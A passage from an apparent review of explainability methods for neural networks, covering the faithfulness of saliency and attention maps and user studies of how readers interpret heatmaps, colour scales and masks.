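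Deletion also works badly when evidence is redundant. If a photograph contains two dogs and either is enough for the answer "dog", covering one changes little. An occlusion map could then give both dogs low scores. The map would correctly measure the effect of covering each dog separately, but a reader who concluded that the network ignores dogs would be wrong.

### How far saliency methods disagree

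Different methods can give different maps of the same prediction even when each does exactly what its definition requires. Take a model with two inputs whose output is the larger of them, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$, and suppose that $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2.9$. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, four common methods give these scores:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
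| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 0 |
| Set each input to zero in turn | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1.55 | 1.45 |

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. $x_1$ contributes 3 if it is added first and 0.1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1.55. After software scales each map to its own maximum, the first three methods each show one bright input and one dark one, while the Shapley values show two bright inputs. The first three pictures agree even though the scores behind them differ by a factor of 30. None of the scores is wrong, because each measures a different property of the same model.

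The same example shows why a gradient map can change abruptly. If $x_2$ rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the output only moves from 3 to 3.1, but the gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured such instability on 1,000 test images per dataset. It compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small malicious changes to its input. Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels. On images of clothing, a measure of this concentration rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for plain gradients. But the maps changed more relative to the change in the output (13.12, against 11.03 with ordinary training).

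Adding a smoothing step inside the network brought the second figure down to 11.77. The ordinarily trained networks still had the best score of this kind for both gradients and Integrated Gradients on all three datasets. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy, from 96.3% to 70.8% on a set of ten classes of photograph. Neat, concentrated maps therefore depend partly on how the network was trained. An unstable gradient map may be faithful, as in the two-input model, but it describes only the effect of very small changes to the photograph and is of little use for larger ones.

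Cedro and Chlebus compared five methods on real images. They computed maps with each method for 11 image networks and compared each map with a mask, an outline of the relevant region. The masks mark the diseased area in the chest X-rays and the animal in the pet photographs. If a mask covered 1,000 pixels, they took the map's 1,000 highest-scoring pixels and calculated the share that fell inside the mask. A useful baseline is the score of a random map, which would be about equal to the share of the image that the mask covers.

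| Images | Share of the image inside the mask | Share of top pixels inside the mask, across all networks and methods |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 19.5–37.7% |
| Pet photographs | 29.7% | 29.3–45.8% |
| X-rays, collapsed lung | 1.4% | 0.9–3.3% |

Many of the maps were hardly better than chance at finding the annotated region, although nearly all the networks classified the COVID-19 and pet images almost perfectly. Larger networks did not reliably have better maps. The best method for matching the masks varied with the images. Feature permutation, which swaps one patch between images and measures the loss in performance, was best for nine of the 11 networks on the COVID-19 X-rays. Grad-CAM was best for nine of the 11 on the pet photographs.

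These scores do not show how many of the maps are wrong. A network may diagnose a collapsed lung from something outside the lung, such as a chest tube inserted to treat it, and a faithful map would then highlight an area outside the mask. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on cues elsewhere in the image. The masks for collapsed lungs are also so small that a slight misplacement sharply lowers the score. To tell whether the map or the network is at fault, a researcher has to know what the network uses, which generally requires planting a known cue for it to rely on.

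### What a score cannot reveal even in principle

Some of the disagreement has a mathematical basis. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are *complete*: the scores of all inputs add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. Completeness sounds like a guarantee, but it leaves a lot open. Compare two models with a single input, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1:

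$$f(x)=x, \qquad g(x)=3x-2x^2$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual value, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both. But the slope at $x = 1$ is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so a slight increase in the input raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$. Someone who knows only the score can only guess whether the output will rise or fall.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For reasonably rich model classes, which include most neural networks, such a method can fail to beat random guessing at questions about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether the output would change if a feature were slightly different,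 or whether the model responds to that feature at all for similar photographs. The theorem applies to both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

The theorem concerns what the scores can guarantee when the model could be any member of the class. A particular trained network may be much smoother than $g$, and then the scores may be a decent guide. But the user would have to establish that smoothness separately, since the map looks the same either way. Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding on the question first and then running the model on altered inputs to answer it, which often takes little compute for one photograph.

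### Moving attention to other words

In an attention heatmap the plotted numbers are themselves part of the computation, so researchers can change them and leave everything else alone. Jain and Wallace did this in two ways in 2019. They shuffled the attention weights at random among the words of a text. They also searched for the most different set of weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. If $\alpha$ is the original set, $\tilde\alpha$ the new one and $\hat{y}$ the output, the search is

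$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha,\tilde\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha),\hat{y}(\tilde\alpha)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when two sets of attention weights are identical and about 0.69 when they put all their weight on different words. Total variation distance (TVD) measures the change in the output probabilities, so it is 0.005 if "negative" goes from 90% to 89.5%. The search succeeded for many texts, including the review where attention moved from "waste" to "was".

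Serrano and Smith, also in 2019, set chosen attention weights to zero instead of moving them, and rescaled the rest to sum to one. As Kadem and Zheng recount, removing the words with the most attention often had little effect, while removing words with little attention sometimes did great damage. Gradients and attention weights also gave different results for which words were important. This experiment tests the usual reading of a heatmap more directly, because readers assume that the prediction depends on a dark word.

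Wiegreffe and Pinter, whose reply argued that one valid explanation doesn't exclude another, also ran experiments. They first gave every word the same weight. On some of the datasets the network did about as well as before, so attention contributed little to its performance, and those datasets could not show whether attention explains anything. They then trained networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights, which is a stricter requirement than finding new weights for one text at a time. Finally, they fed each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The weights from ordinary training helped this network more than the weights trained to be different.

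That last result gives substantial support to the defenders of attention, because it shows that the trained weights contain more information about which words are useful for the task than arbitrary alternatives do. It doesn't show that the darkest word caused a particular prediction. That would require the prediction to change when the word loses its weight, and in these networks it often didn't.

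Similar findings exist for whole attention heads in transformers. Kadem and Zheng describe experiments by Michel and colleagues, who switched off each of the 144 heads of the language model BERT in turn and found that most contributed little to performance. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the important ones. However, if two heads do the same job, switching off either one alone has little effect, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that neither matters.

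### What a bright attention cell leaves out

There are several reasons why a large weight may have a small effect. The simplest is a short value vector. Suppose that a position takes information from two words:

| Word | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Second | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 |

The first word has the darker cell, but the second contributes five times as much. A better picture would plot the last column, which is what Han, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *C2DLM*, do with a formula that they credit to Kobayashi and colleagues:

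$$\widetilde{A}_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $\lVert v_j\rVert$ is the length of the value vector at $j$. Han and colleagues used the weighted map to train a language model to attend to causes rather than effects, and the model improved on reasoning tasks. The improvement comes from the whole training method, so it is not evidence that the weighted map explains predictions better. The weighted map can still overstate a position's influence, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel each other, and later layers may not use the direction in which a long vector points.

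Han and colleagues introduced the weighting because of *attention sinks*, positions that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. These are usually the first tokens of a text, and Vig had already interpreted heavy attention to them as a null result.

Dangal and Shakya ran into this when they measured how attention falls with distance in several language models. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model with about 1.2 billion weights, attention to a token 95 positions back was 13% of the attention to a token five positions back. At 100 positions it was 367%. Because of how they sampled positions, the token at that distance was also the first token of the text. They excluded the measurement, which could otherwise have been misread as evidence that the model gives special weight to words 100 tokens back.

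Attention weights are also always positive, even when the information they let through counts against the prediction. For example, a film-review classifier might start from a score of 0.6 and call a review positive if the total is above zero. It gives "dull" a weight of 0.7 and "great" a weight of 0.3, and their value vectors change the score by −1 and +1 per unit of weight. The total is 0.6 − 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.2, so the classifier calls the review positive. The heatmap shades "dull" darkest, even though that word lowered the score.

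Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability Through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether an explanation's weight for a feature correctly shows whether that feature supports or suppresses the prediction. Most of the methods they tried had trouble with this, and raw attention was among the worst. This matters because people very often use heatmaps to check that a model "looked at the right words", and a model can give the right word a large weight but still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

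Attention heatmaps are harder to interpret in deeper layers because the vector at each word's position may already contain information from other words, a kind of mixing that Jain and Wallace suspected in recurrent networks. Suppose that after a transformer's first layer, 60% of the vector at the position of "bank" comes from "river", and that in the second layer the output position puts a weight of 0.9 on "bank". The second layer's heatmap shows "bank" as dominant, although 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of what the output position receives comes from "river".

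Attention rollout is meant to correct for this. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* found that rollout scores matched gradients and the effects of removing tokens better than raw weights did. The paper also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes and computes how much could pass from each input to the output. According to Mondal and Jagtap, rollout tends to give sharper maps and flow more diffuse ones.

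Both methods still use only attention weights, so they leave out the length and sign of the value vectors and the layers between attention steps that transform each position separately. Mondal and Jagtap also describe a method by Chefer and colleagues that starts from one class's score and passes relevance back through every layer, including the bypass. The resulting map is specific to that class, unlike rollout's. It is a saliency map that uses attention, so it needs the same tests as other saliency maps.

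### Redistributing attention in language models

The experiments of 2019 used older networks that classify texts. The July 2026 test by Dangal and Shakya, which gave function words and punctuation more attention, used transformers that predict the next word. Their hypothesis was that such tokens help a model to carry information across a sentence. They added a bonus $B(j)$ to the match score of every such token before the softmax:

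$$A'(q,j)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+B(j)\right)[q,j]$$

$A'(q,j)$ is the new weight from position $q$ to position $j$, and $B(j)$ is zero for all other tokens. The researchers applied the bonus in every head and layer. With the largest bonus, 2.0, average attention to these tokens from five positions away rose from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

OPT-1.3B improved by 2.82 percentage points at a distance of 15 tokens but got worse by 1.53 points at 40 tokens, with no net gain. LLaMA-3.2-3B may have been harmed, as it got worse by up to 5.03 points, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does and does not determine how well it does it.

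Moving attention changed OPT-1.3B's predictions, so attention had an effect. But the model's attention to useful words did not mean that more attention to them would help. The shift was also small compared with the one in Jain and Wallace's experiments, which moved nearly all of a text's attention elsewhere. And a bonus applied to every head at once may help in some heads and do harm in others.

For comparison, the researchers inserted extra commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.007, while inserting random words lowered it by 0.029. They suggest that a new comma gives the model another position to compute at, whereas the bonus only makes it weight existing positions more heavily. That may be right, but the random words also went into random places, so part of the commas' advantage may come from their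 placement.

Dangal and Shakya's last experiment is weaker evidence than they take it to be. Each model read four facts about people with invented names, followed by a cue for one of them, and had to rank the right name above the other three. At 80 tokens OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya count this against attention as a guide to retrieval, but attention falls off less steeply with distance in OPT-1.3B, so one would expect that model to do better if attention were a good guide. Both models also did better at longer distances, where attention is lower. This supports their view more strongly, though the spacing between the facts changed as well.

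The models in the study all have fewer than 3.5 billion weights and were not trained to follow instructions, so the results may not apply to the much larger systems in current use. The design is still worth copying because it checks that the intervention changed the attention before testing whether the model's behaviour changed. Without that check, unchanged behaviour could mean either that the intervention didn't change the attention or that the change had no effect on behaviour.

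### Which causal readings each picture supports

| Picture | What a strong colour supports | What needs a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | A very small change to these pixels would move the chosen score | The effect of removing or replacing them |
| Grad-CAM | This region may support the class | Whether the class score falls when the region changes |
| Integrated Gradients | These pixels account for part of the difference from the baseline, along one path | What happens with another baseline or near the photograph |
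| Guided Backpropagation | The region contains structure that the network may respond to | Whether the map would differ for another network |
| Occlusion map | Covering this patch, with this fill, lowered the score | Whether the lost content or the fill was responsible, and what happens when several patches go together |
| Attention heatmap | This head gave a large weight to this position | How much information came through, in which direction, and whether the output needed it |
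| Attention rollout | Much of the attention leads back to this position | The same, and which class it favours |

The tests in the last column need controls. If a Grad-CAM map highlights a chest tube, a researcher can edit the tube out of the X-ray in two or three ways, and also edit out regions of the same size that the map did not highlight. If an attention head seems to connect a pronoun to a name, the researcher can switch off that head and, as controls, several others. If removing the tube or the head changes the output much more than removing the controls does, the researcher can write in the caption that the model used it.

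## Whether readers recover the importance that colour encodes

Readers see only a map's colours and have to infer the scores from them. They can do this roughly for heatmaps over text, although irrelevant features such as word length also affect their judgement. For heatmaps over photographs, the best evidence addresses the narrower question of whether people think a map fits an object.

### Random scores as a test of reading

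Schuff and colleagues ran their main experiment on 150 short sentences from online reviews. They shaded each word red, with a stronger red for a higher score, and presented the shading as an explanation of a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative. For each sentence, crowdworkers rated how important one randomly chosen word was to the model, from 1 to 7. The 50 workers gave 7,500 ratings in total. The order of the sentences and the scores differed from worker to worker. The workers had no practice round, because the researchers wanted to see whether ratings changed with experience.

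The random scores make a word's colour independent of its meaning. If a real explanation gives "terrible" a high score and a reader rates the word 7, the reader may have relied on the colour or reasoned that "terrible" obviously matters in a bad review. With random scores, "terrible" is pale for some readers and deep red for others, so the researchers can compare its ratings with those of "table" at the same shade. But random colouring often looks senseless, and people may rely on their own judgement more than they would with a sensible map.

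To separate the influences, the researchers fitted an ordinal generalised additive mixed model. It assumes that each rating comes from a hidden value $\eta$ on a continuous scale, which is a sum of curves:

$$\eta = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + r_{\text{reader}}$$

The data determine the shape of each curve. The curve for word length shows how ratings change with length when colour and everything else stay the same, and it is flat if length makes no difference. The last term accounts for people who generally give high or low ratings. The full model also includes interactions between pairs of properties and lets the effect of colour vary from person to person.

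Six thresholds turn the hidden value into a rating. In this experiment, a value between 3.29 and 5.15 corresponded to a rating of 4. If a word's colour and other properties give it a value of 5.0, the most likely rating is 4. If a longer word of the same colour gains 0.3, the most likely rating becomes 5.

### What shifted the ratings

Ratings rose steadily with the strength of the red, except very near the maximum. Colour had by far the strongest influence, with a test statistic of 729. No other single property had a statistic above 4.5, though several had statistically significant effects.

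Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters, then fell. Schuff and colleagues think they rose because longer words sit in longer coloured boxes, which show more red. That doesn't explain the fall, and they leave part of it to future work.

Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Long sentences usually contain more shades, and the researchers suggest that this makes people hesitate to call any one of them the maximum. Ratings also depended on a word's rank within its sentence, so the same shade got a higher rating when the neighbouring words were paler. One worker gave "Absolutely" a 3 because it seemed to be the third darkest of four levels. Judging by rank is reasonable if software has scaled each picture to its own maximum, but it misleads readers who compare words across sentences drawn on a shared scale.

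Sentiment had a U-shaped effect on ratings, which were lowest for slightly positive words and higher for strongly positive or strongly negative ones. Readers may have been partly reporting what would matter to them. Ratings also drifted upwards over the 150 sentences. The researchers guess that people start cautiously to leave room for more extreme cases.

Some workers also thought that a word shaded the palest pink had counted but a white one had not counted at all, although scores of 0.02 and 0 are practically the same on this scale.

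The model also shows that people differed widely in how high their ratings were overall and in how steeply those ratings rose with colour. One person may therefore give a shade a 5 while another gives the same shade a 3. This limits what any heatmap can convey about absolute importance, even if each person orders the words correctly.

A second experiment, in German, indicates the size of the smaller effects. Schuff and colleagues asked 25 people to rate how important words in longer sentences were to a supposed fact-checking model. A word in capitals gained 1.91 on the hidden scale over a lower-case word of the same colour. Each step in the rating covered between 1.3 and 2.1 on that scale, so capitals added about one point out of seven, though the estimate is imprecise (standard error 0.96). A capital first letter added about a quarter of a point. Errors of this size can reverse the order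 of two words with similar shades, but they won't make a pale word look more important than a dark one.

### Neighbouring words

People read text in phrases, so the colour of one word may affect how they read the next. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 150 Wikipedia sentences and 100 new participants. Sixty-four participants saw random scores, and 36 saw SHAP values, a kind of Shapley value, from a real language model. The researchers treated two neighbouring words as a unit if they formed a grammatical phrase and occurred together unusually often, as the words in "ice hockey" do.

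With random scores, the colour of the left-hand word in such a unit affected how important the right-hand word seemed. If "New" was darker than "York", people rated "York" as more important than its own shade would suggest, provided "York" had a moderate colour. The researchers call this assimilation. Neighbours outside a unit had the opposite effect, contrast, in which a dark neighbour made the word seem less important.

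These effects are much weaker than the effect of the word's own colour. The test statistics for neighbours lay between 0.5 and 1.5, compared with 581 for the word's own colour, and two of the three significant results were barely so. The pattern also changed with SHAP values, where assimilation and contrast came from the right-hand neighbour within a unit. The researchers suspect this is because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on each other. It is fairly safe to conclude that neighbours can influence readers, but not safe to predict the direction of that influence for a new kind of text.

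The follow-up is more valuable as a replication. The table shows which properties had a significant effect on ratings of ordinary heatmaps. Its third column comes from another experiment by Schuff and colleagues, which used Integrated Gradients scores from a sentiment classifier.

| Property | English reviews, random scores | German, random scores | English reviews, Integrated Gradients | Wikipedia, random scores |
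|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Position in the sequence of sentences | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank of the word's score in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capitalisation | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No | Not tested |

Word length is the only property that appears in the results of every experiment. Some of the differences between the results may come from the texts, since German capitalises all nouns, and others may be due to chance, because each experiment tested many properties at once.

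### Bars and corrected colours

If longer words seem more important because they have more red around them, giving every word the same space should solve the problem. Schuff and colleagues tested this in the experiment with Integrated Gradients. They showed 60 new workers 50 sentences in each of three displays and collected 9,000 ratings. One display was the ordinary heatmap, and another put a bar for each word in a separate area with a fixed top and bottom, so that the word's length no longer affected the mark.

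The third was a heatmap with corrected colours. The researchers used their statistical model from the first experiment to predict how important a word with score $s$ and properties $x$ would seem, and compared this with the same score in a neutral context $x_{\text{ref}}$:

$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

If $b$ is positive, readers will probably overrate the word, so the software makes it paler. If $b$ is negative, the software makes the word darker. The software goes through the sentence many times because changing one word's colour also changes the ranks of the others.

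Bars removed the effect of word length almost completely. Ratings also rose with the score much as they did for the heatmap, so people appear to get the main message from either. The corrected colours did not remove the effect of word length, and they introduced a different distortion. They did remove the upward drift over time, but that drift was not significant for ordinary heatmaps in this experiment. Neither bars nor corrected colours removed most of the other biases. People still judged words by rank when shown bars, although the researchers had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to prevent this.

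Correcting the colours can also give different shades to two words with the same score. Readers then can't use a legend to convert a shade into a number, which makes it harder to check a particular score.

Visualization research gives another reason to expect bars to do well. In classic experiments described in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (Reda, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Cleveland and McGill measured how accurately people read quantities from different kinds of marks. People were most accurate with position on a shared axis, followed by position on separate axes, length, angle, area and finally colour.

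But readers may not want the more accurate display. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by study design, such as systematic review or randomised trial. A transformer suggested a category for each article, and the software marked the words of the abstract according to the transformer's attention weights. It used background colour, the darkness of the text or a bar under each word, and left some abstracts unmarked. After each article, the experts rated how helpful the marked words were from 1 to 5.

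The experts rated bars lowest for every type of article. For systematic reviews, bars averaged 1.75 and background colour 2.58. The experts also found bars more frustrating (49.4 on a workload questionnaire, against 30.3 for background colour and 27.8 for plain text) and reported more effort with them. They did not find the marked words very helpful in any display, but they rated the displayed probability of the model's category above 4 on average.

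Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful the marks seemed, not whether the experts could read the weights correctly. Their bars also sat directly under each word in a long abstract, so the page was much busier than a short sentence with a bar chart. The low ratings may be due more to the weights than to how they were drawn, since the researchers averaged attention over all the heads of the last layer, which need not reflect what decided the category. The results for the 1,000 articles came from only five people, and a different five might have preferred something else. Still, a designer who replaces colour with bars to avoid the word-length effect should check that readers will accept them.

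### Masks, contours and heatmaps over photographs

The designer of a saliency map for a photograph has to decide how much detail about the scores to show. Zhao and colleagues compared three displays of Grad-CAM maps. A binary mask shows only the pixels above a threshold, contours join points with equal scores, and a heatmap gives every score its own colour.

One formula, a transfer function, describes how scores become colours. It has two clamping points, $p_0$ and $p_1$. For a score $t$ between 0 and 1,

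$$T(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t\le p_0\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-p_0}{p_1-p_0} & p_0<t\le p_1\\[2pt] 1 & t>p_1\end{cases}$$

and the colour scale runs from $T=0$ to $T=1$. With $p_0 = 0.2$ and $p_1 = 0.8$, a score of 0.35 becomes 0.25, and everything above 0.8 gets the brightest colour. Moving the points closer together increases the contrast in the middle and hides differences at the ends. When they meet, the heatmap becomes a mask with that threshold. For contours, Zhao and colleagues left the points at 0 and 1 and drew five evenly spaced levels from an adjustable lowest score up to the maximum.

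Ninety people took part, with 30 assigned to each display. Each participant completed 60 trials. In each trial, they saw one photograph with an outlined object and nine versions of the same map, drawn with different thresholds or clamping points. They were asked to select every version that captured the object well, or none.

The researchers chose maps that fit their objects imperfectly, because a perfect or hopeless fit would look the same in any display. They measured overlap as the area that the highlighted region and the object share, divided by the area that they cover together. If $g$ is the share of the object inside the highlighted region and $h$ is the share of the highlighted region on the object, the overlap works out as

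$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1}{1/g + 1/h - 1}$$

This puts a ceiling on the overlap of each kind of map in the experiment:

| Kind of map | Share of the object highlighted | Share of the highlighting on the object | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spills over the object | 75–100% | 0–25% | 0.25 |
| Covers too little of the object | 0–25% | 75–100% | 0.25 |
| Partly on, partly off | 35–65% | 35–65% | 0.48 |

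People selected more versions as the overlap increased, and the number rose more steeply with contours and heatmaps than with masks. The slopes were 8.53 for contours, 7.96 for heatmaps and 4.36 for masks, each with a margin of 1.67. An increase in overlap of 0.2 added about 1.7 selections out of nine for contours, 1.6 for heatmaps and 0.9 for masks. Contours and heatmaps did not differ significantly, though contours took somewhat more mental effort (5.60 against 4.97, with a margin of 0.47).

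Zhao and colleagues conclude that people use the extra detail in a heatmap. They can disregard a dim area beside the polar bear, whereas in a mask that area looks as important as the bear. This is plausible, but a steeper slope may have another cause. The nine masks of a map range from nearly the whole photograph to a few pixels, so some are bound to look wrong. Nine heatmaps with different clamping points may look more alike, so someone who accepts one will tend to accept several.

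People were more tolerant of maps that spilled over the object than of maps that covered too little of it. On average they selected 3.59 versions that spilled over and 2.41 that covered too little. The instructions may have contributed to this. Two of their three criteria for a good fit (covering most of the object and covering its most characteristic parts) count against a map that misses something, while only one counts against a map that includes too much.

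This tolerance matters when a network relies on the background. If a classifier recognises a bird partly by the branch underneath, a faithful map will spill onto the branch, and a person checking the network needs to notice that. In this experiment people often accepted such maps as a good fit. When a map spilled over, they also preferred higher thresholds, which shrink the highlighted region towards the object. A designer can therefore remove the spill by raising the threshold, and the published picture would look better aligned although the scores had not changed.

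The task measures only how participants judged alignment. They did not have to say what the network had predicted, or what it would predict for another photograph. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a map that covers a beagle well while the network predicts "grass". In such a case, a participant could judge the alignment perfectly and still be wrong about the network's prediction.

### Rainbow scales and even scales

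Many saliency maps use a rainbow scale called jet, which runs from blue for low scores through green to red for high ones. Visualization researchers have long advised against such scales and recommended perceptually uniform ones, in which equal steps in the data look like equal steps in colour. If $\Delta E$ is the perceived difference between the colours for two scores $t_1$ and $t_2$, the scale's speed between them is

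$$V = \frac{\Delta E}{t_2 - t_1}$$

A colour scale is uniform if equal differences in score look equally large everywhere on it. On an uneven scale, the step from 0.4 to 0.5 might look five times as large as the step from 0.1 to 0.2, and a reader would see a boundary in the map where the scores change only gradually.

There is good evidence that rainbow colour scales work poorly for some tasks. Reda explains in *Rainbow Colormaps* that people can't tell without a legend whether green means more or less than blue, which makes it hard to compare two points. Reda also cites a study by Borkin and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed heart disease from artery scans less accurately with a rainbow than with a scale running between two contrasting colours. But rainbows work well when people look up the value of a colour, because a colour they can name is easy to find in the legend.

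More recent experiments have complicated the advice. Reda and Szafir (2020), in *Rainbows Revisited*, showed people four coloured fields and asked which one was different. According to Reda and colleagues, people did best with a rainbow scale and worst with a uniform blue scale. In *Rainbow Colormaps*, Reda found that the best scale depends on how the field differs. People see a rainbow as a handful of separate colour bands, which help them notice a change in the overall distribution but distract them from a small local feature, so a scale with few colours works better for local differences.

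People reading a saliency map may want to see the overall distribution, to judge whether the network relied mainly on the animal or the background, or a local feature, such as a small watermark. In one of Reda's experiments, people did substantially better when they could switch between two colour scales for the same data. An online saliency map could easily offer this.

The scores also affect how well a scale works. Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, point out that the usual measures of a scale's quality ignore the data. For scores $f(x)$ along a line through the picture and a colour scale $\gamma$, the change in colour at a point is

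$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\gamma(f(x)) = \gamma'(f(x))\,f'(x)$$

so it depends on both the speed of the scale at that score and the steepness of the scores. Suppose that 90% of the pixels in a saliency map score below 0.2. On a uniform scale they share only a fifth of the available colour difference, which is the problem that Smilkov and colleagues reduce by capping extreme scores. Stretching the low end of the colour scale would also reveal more, but it would make unimportant regions look more important than they are.

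Readers seem to rely on the most striking colours more than on overall brightness. In *Science in a Blink*, Mateevitsi, Papka and Reda (2024) showed 150 people pairs of coloured fields for 1.5 seconds and asked which had the higher average or the greater variation. People needed a difference of 7.7% of the full range to judge averages correctly three times out of four, and 40.1% to judge variation equally well. When they described how they judged averages, 59.2% of the features they mentioned concerned the colour of the peaks and 19.8% concerned brightness. People did worse on both tasks with plain greyscale than with a scale of several hues.

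Mateevitsi and colleagues warn that prominent peaks could make people overestimate the average of a field whose values are otherwise low. Saliency maps often show one bright spot on a dark background, which fits this pattern. But the experiment used artificial terrain and very brief glances, so the size of the error for someone studying a saliency map is unknown.

Whether dark or light means "more" also affects how quickly people read a map. Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues (2020), in *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations*, showed students maps of animal sightings on an imaginary planet, always with a legend, and asked which side had more. In the first experiment, with 60 students in the analysis, they answered faster when darker meant more, even if the map had an obvious light hotspot. The expectation that a hotspot means "more" overrode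 the preference for dark only when hotspots were a reliable clue and stood out strongly. Even then, people were faster with dark hotspots than with light ones.

Many saliency heatmaps reverse the expectation that darker means more. In those of Zhao and colleagues, dark meant unimportant and bright yellow meant important. Sibrel and colleagues found that people answered more slowly when the colours were reversed in this way, but they excluded anyone who was less than 90% accurate, so their results don't show that people would misread such a map if it had a legend. Many published figures have no legend, which leaves readers with only their expectations to go on. People also tend to expect more opaque colours to mean more. On a white page this agrees with the expectation that darker means more, but on a dark photograph the two can conflict.

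*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) notes that a jet overlay mixes its colours with the photograph's and leaves unimportant regions visible, so they draw attention. It tests an alternative that blurs the unimportant regions and leaves the important ones sharp. Blurring avoids clashing colours and needs no legend, but it makes it harder to see what the network ignored, and small differences in blur are probably hard to judge.

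Results on colour conflict, and the best display can change with the data, the task or a small detail such as line thickness. Because nobody can run an experiment for every combination, Reda and colleagues propose evaluating visualizations with computer models of human vision that take the finished picture as input. Such a model could help detect a faint region or a false boundary in a saliency map. It is less clear how it would predict that a reader will discount a full stop highlighted in red, because that error depends on their beliefs about language.

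### Which errors design can reduce

Design helps most with errors that come from the marks themselves. Separate bars of equal width keep long words from looking more important than short ones. A heatmap or contours let people discount a weak region that a mask would show at full strength. A legend shows whether dark or bright means more important, and a scale whose lightness changes in one direction gives the colours an obvious order. For photographs, stating the threshold or clamping points lets readers know that weaker regions may be missing.

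Changing the display's design does less to correct errors that come from comparison and expectation. People judged words by their rank even when the bars had a fixed top and bottom. They also read neighbouring words as phrases and gave extra weight to emotional words. Neither new display in Schuff and colleagues' experiments reliably corrected such habits. Scoring whole phrases might reduce the effect of neighbours, though Jacovi and colleagues did not test this. A few practice examples might reduce the drift in ratings over time, since ratings levelled off after about half of the sentences in the German experiment.

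Despite the remaining errors, an ordinary heatmap is usually enough for finding the two or three most important words in a sentence, because colour influences readers much more than the other factors do. It is a poor way to find out whether one word mattered twice as much as another, or whether a word mattered more in this sentence than in the last. Printing the scores next to the words would be simpler for those questions.

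## Whether readers can tell which class or concept a map refers to

A reader can interpret a heatmap's colours correctly and still not know which class or concept the map refers to. Suppose the brightest region in a photograph is a dog's head. The map may refer to the score for "dog", the score for "husky" or the lead of "husky" over "shih-tzu". Within that region, the network may be responding to the shape of the muzzle, the texture of the fur or the edge of a collar. The highlighted region is the same in every case, but a reader who assumes the wrong class or concept will wrongly predict how the network responds to a photograph with a different breed or no collar.

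A caption can state the class but not the property, because an ordinary saliency map doesn't record it.

### One photograph, several questions

Elisha and colleagues' taxonomy of saliency maps, published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, has two axes. The *reference frame* is pointwise if the map explains one class by itself ("why husky?") and contrastive if it explains one class over another ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The *granularity* is how broad the classes are, from a single breed to a group such as all dogs. Some questions are mixed, such as "why husky and not other dogs?"

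A toy model shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that each class score is a sum of contributions from three regions of a photograph:

| Score | Muzzle | Fur markings | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Husky" | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| "Shih-tzu" | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| "Tabby" | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| "Persian cat" | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| "Husky" minus "shih-tzu" | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both dogs | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Both dogs minus both cats | 8 | 0 | 0 |

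The map for "husky" is brightest on the muzzle. The muzzle counts equally toward both breeds, and only the markings separate them, so a reader who wants to know why the model did not answer "shih-tzu" might wrongly conclude that the muzzle decided it. The collar appears in both pointwise maps, which each explain one breed alone, but not in the contrastive maps, which show what favors one breed over the other.

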